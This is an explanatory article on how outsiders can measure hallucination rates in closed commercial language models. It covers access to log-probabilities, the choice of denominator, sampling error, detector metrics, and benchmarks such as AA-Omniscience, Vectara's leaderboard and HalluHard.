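# Measuring hallucination in closed-source language models without access to internals

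## What a hallucination rate is and what an outside tester can see

Large language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Some of that text is fluent but wrong, which researchers call hallucination. People who buy, regulate or study these models want to know how often it happens, but this is awkward to measure from outside for the best-known commercial models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their GPT, Claude and Gemini models, so anyone can send questions and read the replies. The companies do not release the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, or the activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while it runs. Weights and activations together are a model's internals. A closed model is one that outsiders can query but whose internals they cannot inspect.

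A hallucination rate is the share of answers or claims in a stated set that are hallucinations, or the share of questions that produce one. Studies use different sets and different tests for hallucination, so two published rates for the same model can differ widely without either being wrong.

### Two kinds of error

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false, or that its designated source does not support. The first kind, a factuality error, is judged against facts about the world. The second, a faithfulness error, is judged against a text in the prompt, such as a document the user wants summarised.

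Suppose a travel leaflet reads "Sydney, the capital of Australia, hosted the Olympic Games in 2000", and a tester asks two models to summarise it. The first returns "Sydney hosted the Olympics in 2000, and Melbourne hosted them in 1956." The claim about Melbourne is true but not in the leaflet, so it is a faithfulness error but not a factuality error. The second returns "Sydney is the capital of Australia." The leaflet supports this claim, but it is a factuality error because the capital is Canberra. A tester who checks the summaries against the leaflet would therefore fail the first model and pass the second, while one who checks them against an encyclopedia would do the reverse.

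Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test for hallucination, judge factuality against world knowledge at a given time. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that states the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25% when the latest figure is 5.00%, an answer that could have been correct a few months earlier.

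### What the providers return

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that detect hallucinations, sorts those methods by the access they need. Black-box methods use only the text a model returns. Gray-box methods also use the probabilities the model assigns at each step to every token that could come next. Some providers return the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities (the natural logarithm of 0.6 is about −0.51, and that of 0.01 is about −4.6). A very low value can mark a place where the model had several plausible alternatives. White-box methods need the model's internals, which for a closed model means working at the company or with its permission.

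Much therefore depends on which models still return log-probabilities. *Surrogate Fidelity*, published in June 2026 by a group at Meta (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families from its experiments on the ground that neither exposes log-probabilities, but some GPT-5 models do. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept requests for log-probabilities when the developer sets "reasoning effort" to "none", so that the model answers without generating a chain of reasoning first. Any other setting produces an error, and so does any such request to the original GPT-5. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got log-probabilities from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, though on some of them a request for two or more alternative tokens caused a server error.

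The top models in the newer generation are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* repeats the rule that developers must drop log-probabilities from a request unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so testers can't get log-probabilities from either. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it. But Terra's default effort is "medium", so a tester who wants its log-probabilities has to measure a configuration that most customers probably don't use.

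The Meta group's statement appears to hold for Claude. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. The page lists the request for log-probabilities as "Ignored" and the matching response field as "Always empty".

Google used to return log-probabilities for Gemini but has stopped doing so for newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them on Google's cloud platform in July 2025, and the Meta group used them with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Later, users in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that requests to two Gemini 3 previews had begun to fail that day. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post by J_Kvt on Google's developer forum, asked whether this was a bug. The reply was that the models were working as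 intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but this one agrees with what the users saw.

An outsider testing GPT-6 Astra, Claude or Gemini 3 should plan on seeing only the output text. A method that needs probabilities may also suddenly stop working, as happened to users of the Gemini previews.

### The parts of an estimate

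Any estimate from text alone needs a sample of prompts, a fixed set of model settings, a reference for truth, a grader and a ratio. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same. This is why Belikova and Rykov treat hallucination as a property of an evaluated configuration (the input, the output, the evidence and the unit of text being judged) rather than of the model alone.

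The prompts probably matter most. Some test sets use ordinary tasks and record whatever errors occur. Others are designed to provoke errors. According to Belikova and Rykov, PsiloQA withholds the context a model would need to answer, and HaluEval-Wild uses real user queries that are likely to trigger failures. A 40% rate on prompts like these is a valid stress-test result but a poor guide to how often a model will make errors in everyday office work. A third kind of test set contains errors that its builders inserted. These sets can test a method for finding errors, but they can't show how often a model makes them.

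Settings include the exact model version, the instructions that precede the question, the reasoning effort, whether the model can search the web, and controls on randomness such as temperature and top-p. Temperature sets how evenly a model spreads its choices over the possible tokens. Top-p restricts the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. An outsider controls only some of these settings. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that the available parameters may differ from model to model. Anthropic's compatibility layer caps temperature at 1 and ignores the seed, a number that helps make random draws repeatable. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests. A tester therefore can't run all three companies' models under identical conditions, and the best available substitute is to report the conditions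 for each.

The reference for truth may be an answer key, a source document or evidence from a search. Errors in the reference count against the model, so if an answer key is wrong on 2% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly gets a hallucination rate of 2%. The grader is the person or model that compares each answer with the reference, and its mistakes also affect the rate. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to sort each response into correct, hallucination or abstention, where abstention means that the tested model declined to answer or said it didn't know.

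The hallucination rate depends on how the tester counts abstentions. If a model gives 60 correct answers, 20 false ones and 20 abstentions on 100 questions, its rate is 20% of all questions, 25% of the questions it attempted (20 of 80), or 50% of the questions it did not answer correctly (20 of 40). All three are legitimate, and a reader who sees only the percentage in a headline cannot tell which one was used.

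Measuring the hallucination rate of long answers also requires deciding what counts as one claim. The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" contains one error, since her 1911 prize was for chemistry. The rate is 100% if the sentence counts as one claim, but 33% if it is split into a birthplace, a birth year and a prize. Belikova and Rykov point out that the splitting rule sets the score's denominator, so results from different rules are not interchangeable even when the claims are checked the same way.

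### Sampling error

Even with all of that fixed, a sample of prompts gives only an approximate rate. If a share $p$ of $n$ independently drawn prompts produce hallucinations, the standard error of the estimate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval runs about 1.96 standard errors either side. For a 10% rate on 1,000 prompts the standard error is 0.95 percentage points, and the interval is about 8.1% to 11.9%. On 100 prompts it widens to roughly 4% to 16%. Halving the width takes four times as many prompts.

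Gaps between models are noisier still. If one model scores 10% and another 12%, each on its own 1,000 prompts, the 95% margin on the difference is about 2.7 points, so the two-point gap could easily be luck. (Giving both models the same prompts usually helps, since hard questions then count against both.)

The interval also assumes that the answers are independent. Asking 200 questions five times each yields 1,000 answers, but if the model tends to repeat itself, the tester learns little more than 200 answers would have shown. If all five answers always agree, the interval around 10% is about 5.8% to 14.2%. No interval of this sort accounts for a faulty answer key, a biased grader or prompts unlike the ones people really send, and adding more prompts doesn't fix these problems.

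### Finding a single hallucination

A hallucination rate describes a set of answers, but a person reading one answer wants to know whether that answer is true. These are different problems, and a method that solves one may not solve the other. For example, a grader that marks ten false answers as true and ten true answers as false still gets the rate exactly right, because the errors cancel, but it misjudges twenty answers.

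A detector gives each answer a score for how likely it is to be a hallucination. The usual measure of a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting half. Suppose two hallucinations get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers get 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of a hallucination and a correct answer, the detector ranks all but one correctly (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Li and colleagues use AUROC as their main measure and drop abstentions before computing it.

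AUROC depends only on ranking, so it doesn't reflect how common hallucinations are, which affects how useful a detector is in practice. For example, a detector might catch 90% of hallucinations but also flag 10% of correct answers. If 10% of 1,000 answers are hallucinations, it flags 90 hallucinations and 90 correct answers, so half its flags are false alarms. If only 1% are hallucinations, more than 90% of its flags are false alarms.

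Many detectors build their score from entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. For a language model, the outcomes are the possible next tokens or the possible answers. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates, where a model assigns "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. The entropy is about 1.3 bits, or 0.90 with the natural logarithms they use.

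Computing entropy directly requires the full list of probabilities, which closed models do not supply. Pesaranghader and Li suggest asking the same question many times and using the observed frequencies, or borrowing the probabilities of a separate open model, which then reflect that model's uncertainty. Frequencies from a few samples are crude. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, five samples will more often than not be identical, and the estimated entropy will be zero. Even with many samples, entropy measures only disagreement among answers, so it cannot detect a false answer that the model gives every time.

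How much can anyone conclude from a detector's published AUROC? Less than the number suggests, if Belikova and Rykov are right. Their central argument, from October 2026, is that a score belongs to a detector and a benchmark together. In their notation the score of detector $d$ on benchmark $B$ is

$$S(d;B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu_B(\hat{\ell}, \ell)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the benchmark's label for an example, $\hat{\ell}$ is the detector's output converted into the same format, $\mu_B$ is the rule for comparing them, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the benchmark's examples. The benchmark supplies the examples, the labels and the comparison rule, and the conversion also depends on the benchmark. For example, to compute an AUROC for a detector that marks suspect phrases, a tester needs a rule for turning those marks into a verdict on the whole answer.

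Belikova and Rykov used 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark in which several people marked the hallucinated stretches of each text. They treated one person's marks as a detector's output and scored them against everyone else's. When the reference was the characters that a majority of the others had marked, the score was 0.29 under a metric that requires identical boundaries and 0.65 under one that gives credit for overlap. When the reference was every character that at least one other person had marked, the identical-boundaries score fell to 0.07, while the score under their own metric, which rewards any mark inside a reference region, rose from 0.41 to 0.75. The marks being scored were the same in both cases. Belikova and Rykov report an obvious flaw in their metric, which gives a perfect 1.00 for marking a single character in each region, even though this covers about 3% of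 the hallucinated text.

That experiment covers only marking phrases. Belikova and Rykov base their wider claim, about prompts and types of error, on a comparison of how benchmarks are built. Li and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence. They ran 16 detectors over 17 datasets under one protocol and found that a detector's effectiveness depended on the kind of task and on the model that wrote the answers. Those models were all open ones from the Llama and Qwen families, so a high AUROC in this study is an untested prediction of how the same detector would do on answers from Claude or GPT-6.

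## Short questions with an answer key: AA-Omniscience

A tester who already has the right answers can find factuality errors without a detector, by asking the questions and counting the wrong replies. AA-Omniscience works this way. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched it in November 2025 and revised it in October 2026. The test uses only output text, so it works the same way for closed and open models.

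### How the test works

The original version of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions in 42 topics, grouped into business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from facts in authoritative sources, then revised or dropped the bad ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation, which would have tested knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.

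Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard. They wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, so the test measures hallucination on difficult questions. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British. The group concedes that questions written by GPT-5 may favor GPT-5 family models.

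The tested model gets no documents, web search or other tools. Its instructions are to give just the answer, or to admit that it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A grader model then compares the reply with the answer key. In 2025 the grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models the group tried.

The grader gives each reply one of four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, and the key is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the grade is "not attempted". The same grade applies if the model admits ignorance and then mentions two possible names, even if one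 of them is right. The line between correct and partially correct is less clear. The grader's instructions accept "100.2 million" as correct when the key is "100 million", but treat "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the key is 28.

Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The three published measures are then

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

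$$\text{Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model answered wrongly, partially or not at all.

Each model's score comes from one run of the test. When Jackson and colleagues ran it ten times for a few models, the index had a standard deviation below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would be less than half a point on the published scale. These repeats used the same questions, and a new sample of 6,000 questions would add a standard error of about one point.

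### Results from 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, from an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate that the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), put at 48%. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much cheaper model, had an accuracy of only 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. (The announcement gives Haiku's rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another.)

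Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with an index of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that its accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's, so about 53%. Together, these scores imply that it answered about 40% of the questions incorrectly, which is roughly 85% of those it failed to answer correctly. It led because it answered more questions correctly, even though it rarely declined to answer when it didn't have the right answer.

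Scores rose quickly after that. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the standings on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. In October, the company released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published in 2025 and others that had become so easy that they no longer separated models. It also added new questions, fixed ambiguous or faulty ones, and now uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

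Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79% at its maximum effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) accordingly describes Carbon in its headline as the least likely to hallucinate.

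LFM3-1.7B is a tiny model, so its place near the top is surprising. On the old version in September, the lowest hallucination rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which is also tiny. Models of that size can answer few expert questions correctly, so they can only get such a low rate by declining nearly all of them.

An outsider could easily miss that the Claude scores describe a service in which more than one model may answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's default fallback, which sends requests flagged for safety to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. For the earlier Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 handled 9% of AA-Omniscience questions.

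Even one model's published rate can change. The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 55% for Fable 5 at its launch in June. By September, Artificial Analysis was reporting 63.6%, still using the old questions. The cause is unclear. Artificial Analysis (2026) moved some of its answer checks to a newer grading model in August, but this changed most models' overall scores by less than a point. A rerun under different settings would explain the increase equally well.

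### What the percentage is a percentage of

Fable 5.2's published scores imply that it hallucinates about 12%, 13% or 57% of the time, depending on which questions are counted. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 mean that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is about 13% of the questions it tried to answer (12 of 91) and about 57% of those it failed to answer correctly (12 of 21). Artificial Analysis calls the last figure the hallucination rate. Because the published scores are rounded, that rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

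More precise figures for Fable 5.1 confirm the arithmetic. In September Artificial Analysis reported that the model had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, and that it answered 93.4% of the questions. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the 32.8% of questions not answered correctly gives 23.8% answered wrongly. Subtracting that from 67.2% gives 43.4, which matches the published score of 43. Correct and wrong answers account for 91.0% of the questions, so the other 2.4% that the model answered were presumably partially correct. The calculation for Fable 5.2 leaves out partially correct answers, but a share this small would barely change the 13%.

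Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% is comparable to the 57%, not to the 12% or 13%. Carbon isn't among the top three net scores, so its net score is at most 64, which with a 4% hallucination rate
caps its accuracy at about 66%. Fable 5.2 therefore answers at least 13 more questions in every hundred correctly. But Carbon is wrong on less than 5% of all questions whatever its accuracy, compared with 12% for Fable. Carbon also has a lower error rate on attempted questions unless its accuracy is below about 25%, which is hard to believe of a leading model. Martindale's headline still holds when the denominator changes, but the fourteenfold gap between 4% and 57% doesn't measure how much safer Carbon's answers are for a user.

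The comparison between GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku is less robust. Haiku looks three times as reliable by their published hallucination rates (26%, against 81% for GPT-5), but it also gave far fewer correct answers, which matters to someone deciding whether to believe an answer.

| Model and test version | Correct | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of correct and wrong answers | Wrong, out of all questions not answered correctly | Net score |
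|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, v1 | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, v1 | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1 | 67% | 24% | 26% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% | 67 |

Of the answers that were either right or wrong, 56% of GPT-5's were wrong and 58% of Haiku's. This narrowly reverses the order of the two models, which may reverse again once partial answers count as attempts. Jackson and colleagues report that the lowest attempt rate of any model was 42% and the next lowest was 65%. Haiku's correct and wrong answers cover only 38% of its questions, so the 42% is almost certainly Haiku's, which would make 52% of its attempts wrong (22 out of 42). GPT-5's figure on the same basis is between 49% and 56%, depending on how many partial answers it gave. We can't tell from these numbers which model's answers were more trustworthy,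 but a reader had about equal reason to doubt an answer from either, and Haiku gave far fewer answers.

The best denominator depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know how many false statements will reach its customers needs wrong answers as a share of all questions. Someone who has received an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong needs them as a share of attempts. The Artificial Analysis rate suits a researcher who wants to know what a model does when it lacks the answer. It also has the advantage that adding questions every model gets right would leave it unchanged, but would lower the other two rates.

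### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, that two stages of training lead models to answer questions when they don't know the answer.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with the apparently easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. Any model can be turned into a sorter by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. If the sorter makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many false statements. In their notation,

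$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

$\text{err}$ is the share of generated statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the sorter's error rate on an even mix of true and false statements ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of plausible true and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a sorter can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. By this argument, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

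Later training could in principle teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages this. Suppose a model's best guess has a probability $q$ of being right. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, guessing scores $q$ points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing is therefore better whenever $q$ is above zero, even if it is 1%, so a model that always admits uncertainty will score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

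Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which used a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

This is hard to dispute as a statement about test scores. It is less certain that the scores cause hallucination to persist, because that depends on how companies train their models, and the paper has no experiment in which a change of grading made a model hallucinate less. There is good evidence, though, that how often a model guesses depends partly on its instructions. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes how the research group tested models on 1,000 short factual questions. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%.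 In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding a short note telling models that a wrong guess carries no penalty and is more useful than "I don't know". Across the models it retested, refusals fell from an average of 15% of questions to under 1%.

Epoch AI reports only the share of correct answers, the kind of grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise. But it aims to measure knowledge, and it tells the models how they will be graded. The score is useless as a measure of hallucination because models given this instruction guess wrong on nearly every question they can't answer, instead of declining.

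### Do penalties fix the problem?

The remedy proposed by Kalai and colleagues is to subtract points for wrong answers and to announce the rule in the prompt. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then beats abstaining exactly when the model's confidence is above the target:

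$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \iff q > t$$

A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.)

AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, which implies a confidence target of 50%. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth of 36 in November 2025, with a hallucination rate of 0%. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation and add that no real model came close to declining every question. The highest refusal rate was 58%.

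This is a limitation of the hallucination rate, which should always be read alongside accuracy. But the index is arguably working as intended. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, using no model on these questions was better than using most of the models available in 2025. A year later, a score of 0 is far below the top scores because the leading models know far more of the answers.

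The size of the penalty for a wrong answer is harder to settle, because it changes how models rank. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could subtract half a point instead of one. GPT-5 would then have scored about 14 and Haiku about 5, which reverses their order on the index. The two would tie at a penalty of about 0.83. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would score about −29, well below the zero that a model gets for never answering, while Gemini 4 Carbon would stay above zero as long as its accuracy was over about 30%. Users could reasonably choose different models from the same results, depending on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

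Recalculating like this isn't quite fair, because the models might have answered fewer questions if the prompt had stated a nine-point penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the confidence target for that reason. They argue that without it, no single model can be best for every penalty unless it is always right. The AA-Omniscience prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but not how much better. It therefore leaves unclear whether a model that is 40% sure of an answer should give it, and part of the ranking reflects how different models handle this. A tester could instead run the same questions with several stated targets and check whether each model's error rate falls as the target rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and testing for it requires only output text.

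They also argue that a separate hallucination test won't change much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. Artificial Analysis has partly addressed this problem by including AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, its overall ranking of models. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%.

This combination can lower a strong model's score when the model learns more answers. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it now declines. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80% and its wrong answers would stay at 12%. But its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because the wrong answers would make up 12 of 20 failures instead of 12 of 21. On the Intelligence Index, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination. Its net score, by contrast, would rise by one point.

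### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

All of this assumes that the answer key is right, but the key to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, later needed correction. According to Epoch AI, human workers supplied the questions, and OpenAI selected them to be difficult for GPT-4. Google later produced SimpleQA Verified, the 1,000-question set that Epoch AI now uses, mainly by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and making the answer key more accurate.

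Selecting hard questions tends to raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If a test's builder starts with 1,000 questions, 20 of which have a wrong key, and keeps only those where a model disagrees with the key, a model that knows 80% of the answers will leave 196 questions it got wrong and up to 20 with a wrong key. The share of wrong keys then rises from 2% to as much as about 9%. AA-Omniscience has the same risk, because its builders selected for difficulty and then removed the easiest questions for version 1.1. They also corrected faulty questions at the same time, which should have offset this at least partly.

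Wrong answer keys distort the scores of the best models most. Suppose 3% of the keys in version 1.1 were wrong and Fable 5.2 answered all of those questions correctly. Its real error rate would be 9% of all questions instead of 12%, and its hallucination rate would be 50% instead of 57%. A model that knew everything would be marked wrong only on the questions with bad keys, so its published hallucination rate would be 100% even if there were very few of them.

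Leaked questions usually cause the opposite error, making a model look more reliable than it is. If a test's questions and answers end up in the model's training data, it can repeat the answers without knowing much else about the subject. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training data, so the best defence is to keep most of the questions secret.

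Artificial Analysis publishes only a sample of the questions. At the launch of version 1.1, it compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions. This shows that the two sets are about equally hard. It is only weak evidence that nobody had trained on the public set, because the company had just replaced the 600 questions it published in 2025, and the new ones were presumably too recent for the models to have learned. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, the most likely explanation will be that it trained on them.

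## Summaries and long answers checked by another model

AA-Omniscience can use an answer key because each question has one short answer. A summary or a page of medical advice has no single correct wording, so a grader has to read it and decide which statements are supported. Human graders are slow, and older automatic scores such as ROUGE only count the words two texts share. Most large tests now use another language model or a trained classifier as the grader, which leaves more room for grading mistakes than an answer key does.

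### Vectara's test of summaries

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has ranked models on a public leaderboard since 2023. It gives each model an article and asks for a short summary that makes no inferences and uses no outside knowledge. The test measures faithfulness errors from the text of the summary alone.

The grader is HHEM, a classifier that Vectara also sells. A classifier sorts its input into categories instead of writing a reply. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. Each summary is counted only once, so one invented detail can count as much as ten. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

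Failing a summary for any unsupported claim favours models that write short summaries. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of lacking support, a perfect grader will fail 9.6% of summaries with 10 claims and 26% of those with 30. Vectara limits summaries to 20% of the article's length and publishes each model's average word count, but it doesn't adjust the rates for length.

The rates also leave out articles that a model declines to summarise. If a model declined the hardest 5% of articles and hallucinated on 3.3% of the rest, its published rate would be 3.3%, but the rate could have been as high as 8.1% if the model had attempted every article. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles that each model summarised, and its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that summarised at least 95%.

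In late 2025 Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles, on which the best models had become hard to tell apart, with 7,731 new ones. About half are simple and half complex, and the longest run to 32,000 tokens. They include a news story about panic attacks and an explanation from a technical manual of how an electronic device starts up. Vectara keeps the articles private, which guards against leaks but prevents outsiders from checking HHEM's results.

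Rates on the new articles were much higher, so a model's old and new scores are not comparable. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which took the lead on AA-Omniscience at about the same time, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. A small, cheap model can do best on this test because knowing many facts doesn't help much with summarising an article, and it gives a model more material to add.

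Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HalluHard* that such tests partly measure whether a model obeys the instruction to stick to the text, and so may not cleanly measure its tendency to hallucinate. That seems right, and it could explain why several strong reasoning models did badly. But a company that wants summaries of its own documents will probably care if the model adds things that aren't in them, whatever the cause.

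With 7,731 articles, the sampling error on a rate of 3.3% is about 0.4 percentage points either way. HHEM's errors could matter much more, and Vectara's announcement gives no figures for them. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by the company's researchers, reports limitations in existing hallucination detectors. The researchers built a second grader, FaithJudge, which gives a language model examples of hallucinations that people have marked, and used it for a separate leaderboard. The new version of the main leaderboard still uses HHEM.

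### HalluHard: long answers with citations

HalluHard tests longer answers on harder subjects. Fan and colleagues assembled 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One is about how survival analysis, a branch of statistics, handles incomplete observations. A separate model then reads the conversation and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources next to the claims they support, and a grader checks those sources.

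For the three subjects other than programming, a model first splits each answer into atomic claims, statements small enough to check one at a time. Claim-by-claim scoring of long answers goes back to FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023. HalluHard's version keeps only claims with a citation and skips hedges and admissions of uncertainty. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 conversations in each subject and sampled five claims from each answer, for at most 1,500 claims per subject.

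The next step is to find evidence. A model writes a search query, looks at five results and decides whether to search again, up to five times. The software downloads the full text of the most promising sources, usually no more than two web pages and one PDF. It then picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.

The grader, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, uses these passages to check whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. If the grader can't decide, a model that can run its own web searches takes over.

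HalluHard's grader downloads the full sources, which is its main improvement over SAFE, an earlier grader that reads only the snippets on a search results page. In one case, SAFE rejected a correct claim about particle physics because the snippets didn't mention it, while HalluHard's grader found the passage in the paper. Reading the full text also catches answers that cite a real source but invent its content. One answer said that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The citation was correct, but according to the paper, SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time.

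In HalluHard, a claim fails if the source supports only part of it, or if any detail of the citation is wrong. The grader rejected one reference that two human annotators had accepted, because it gave an article's last page as 644 instead of 645. The hallucination rate therefore includes true statements with faulty citations and leaves out false statements with no citation, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the statements are false.

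### Results with and without web search

Fan and colleagues tested 17 configurations of models from 2025. They ran two of the strongest models, GPT-5.2 with reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without web search.

| Model | Legal, per claim | Research, per claim | Medical, per claim | Programming, per answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
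| GPT-5.2, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

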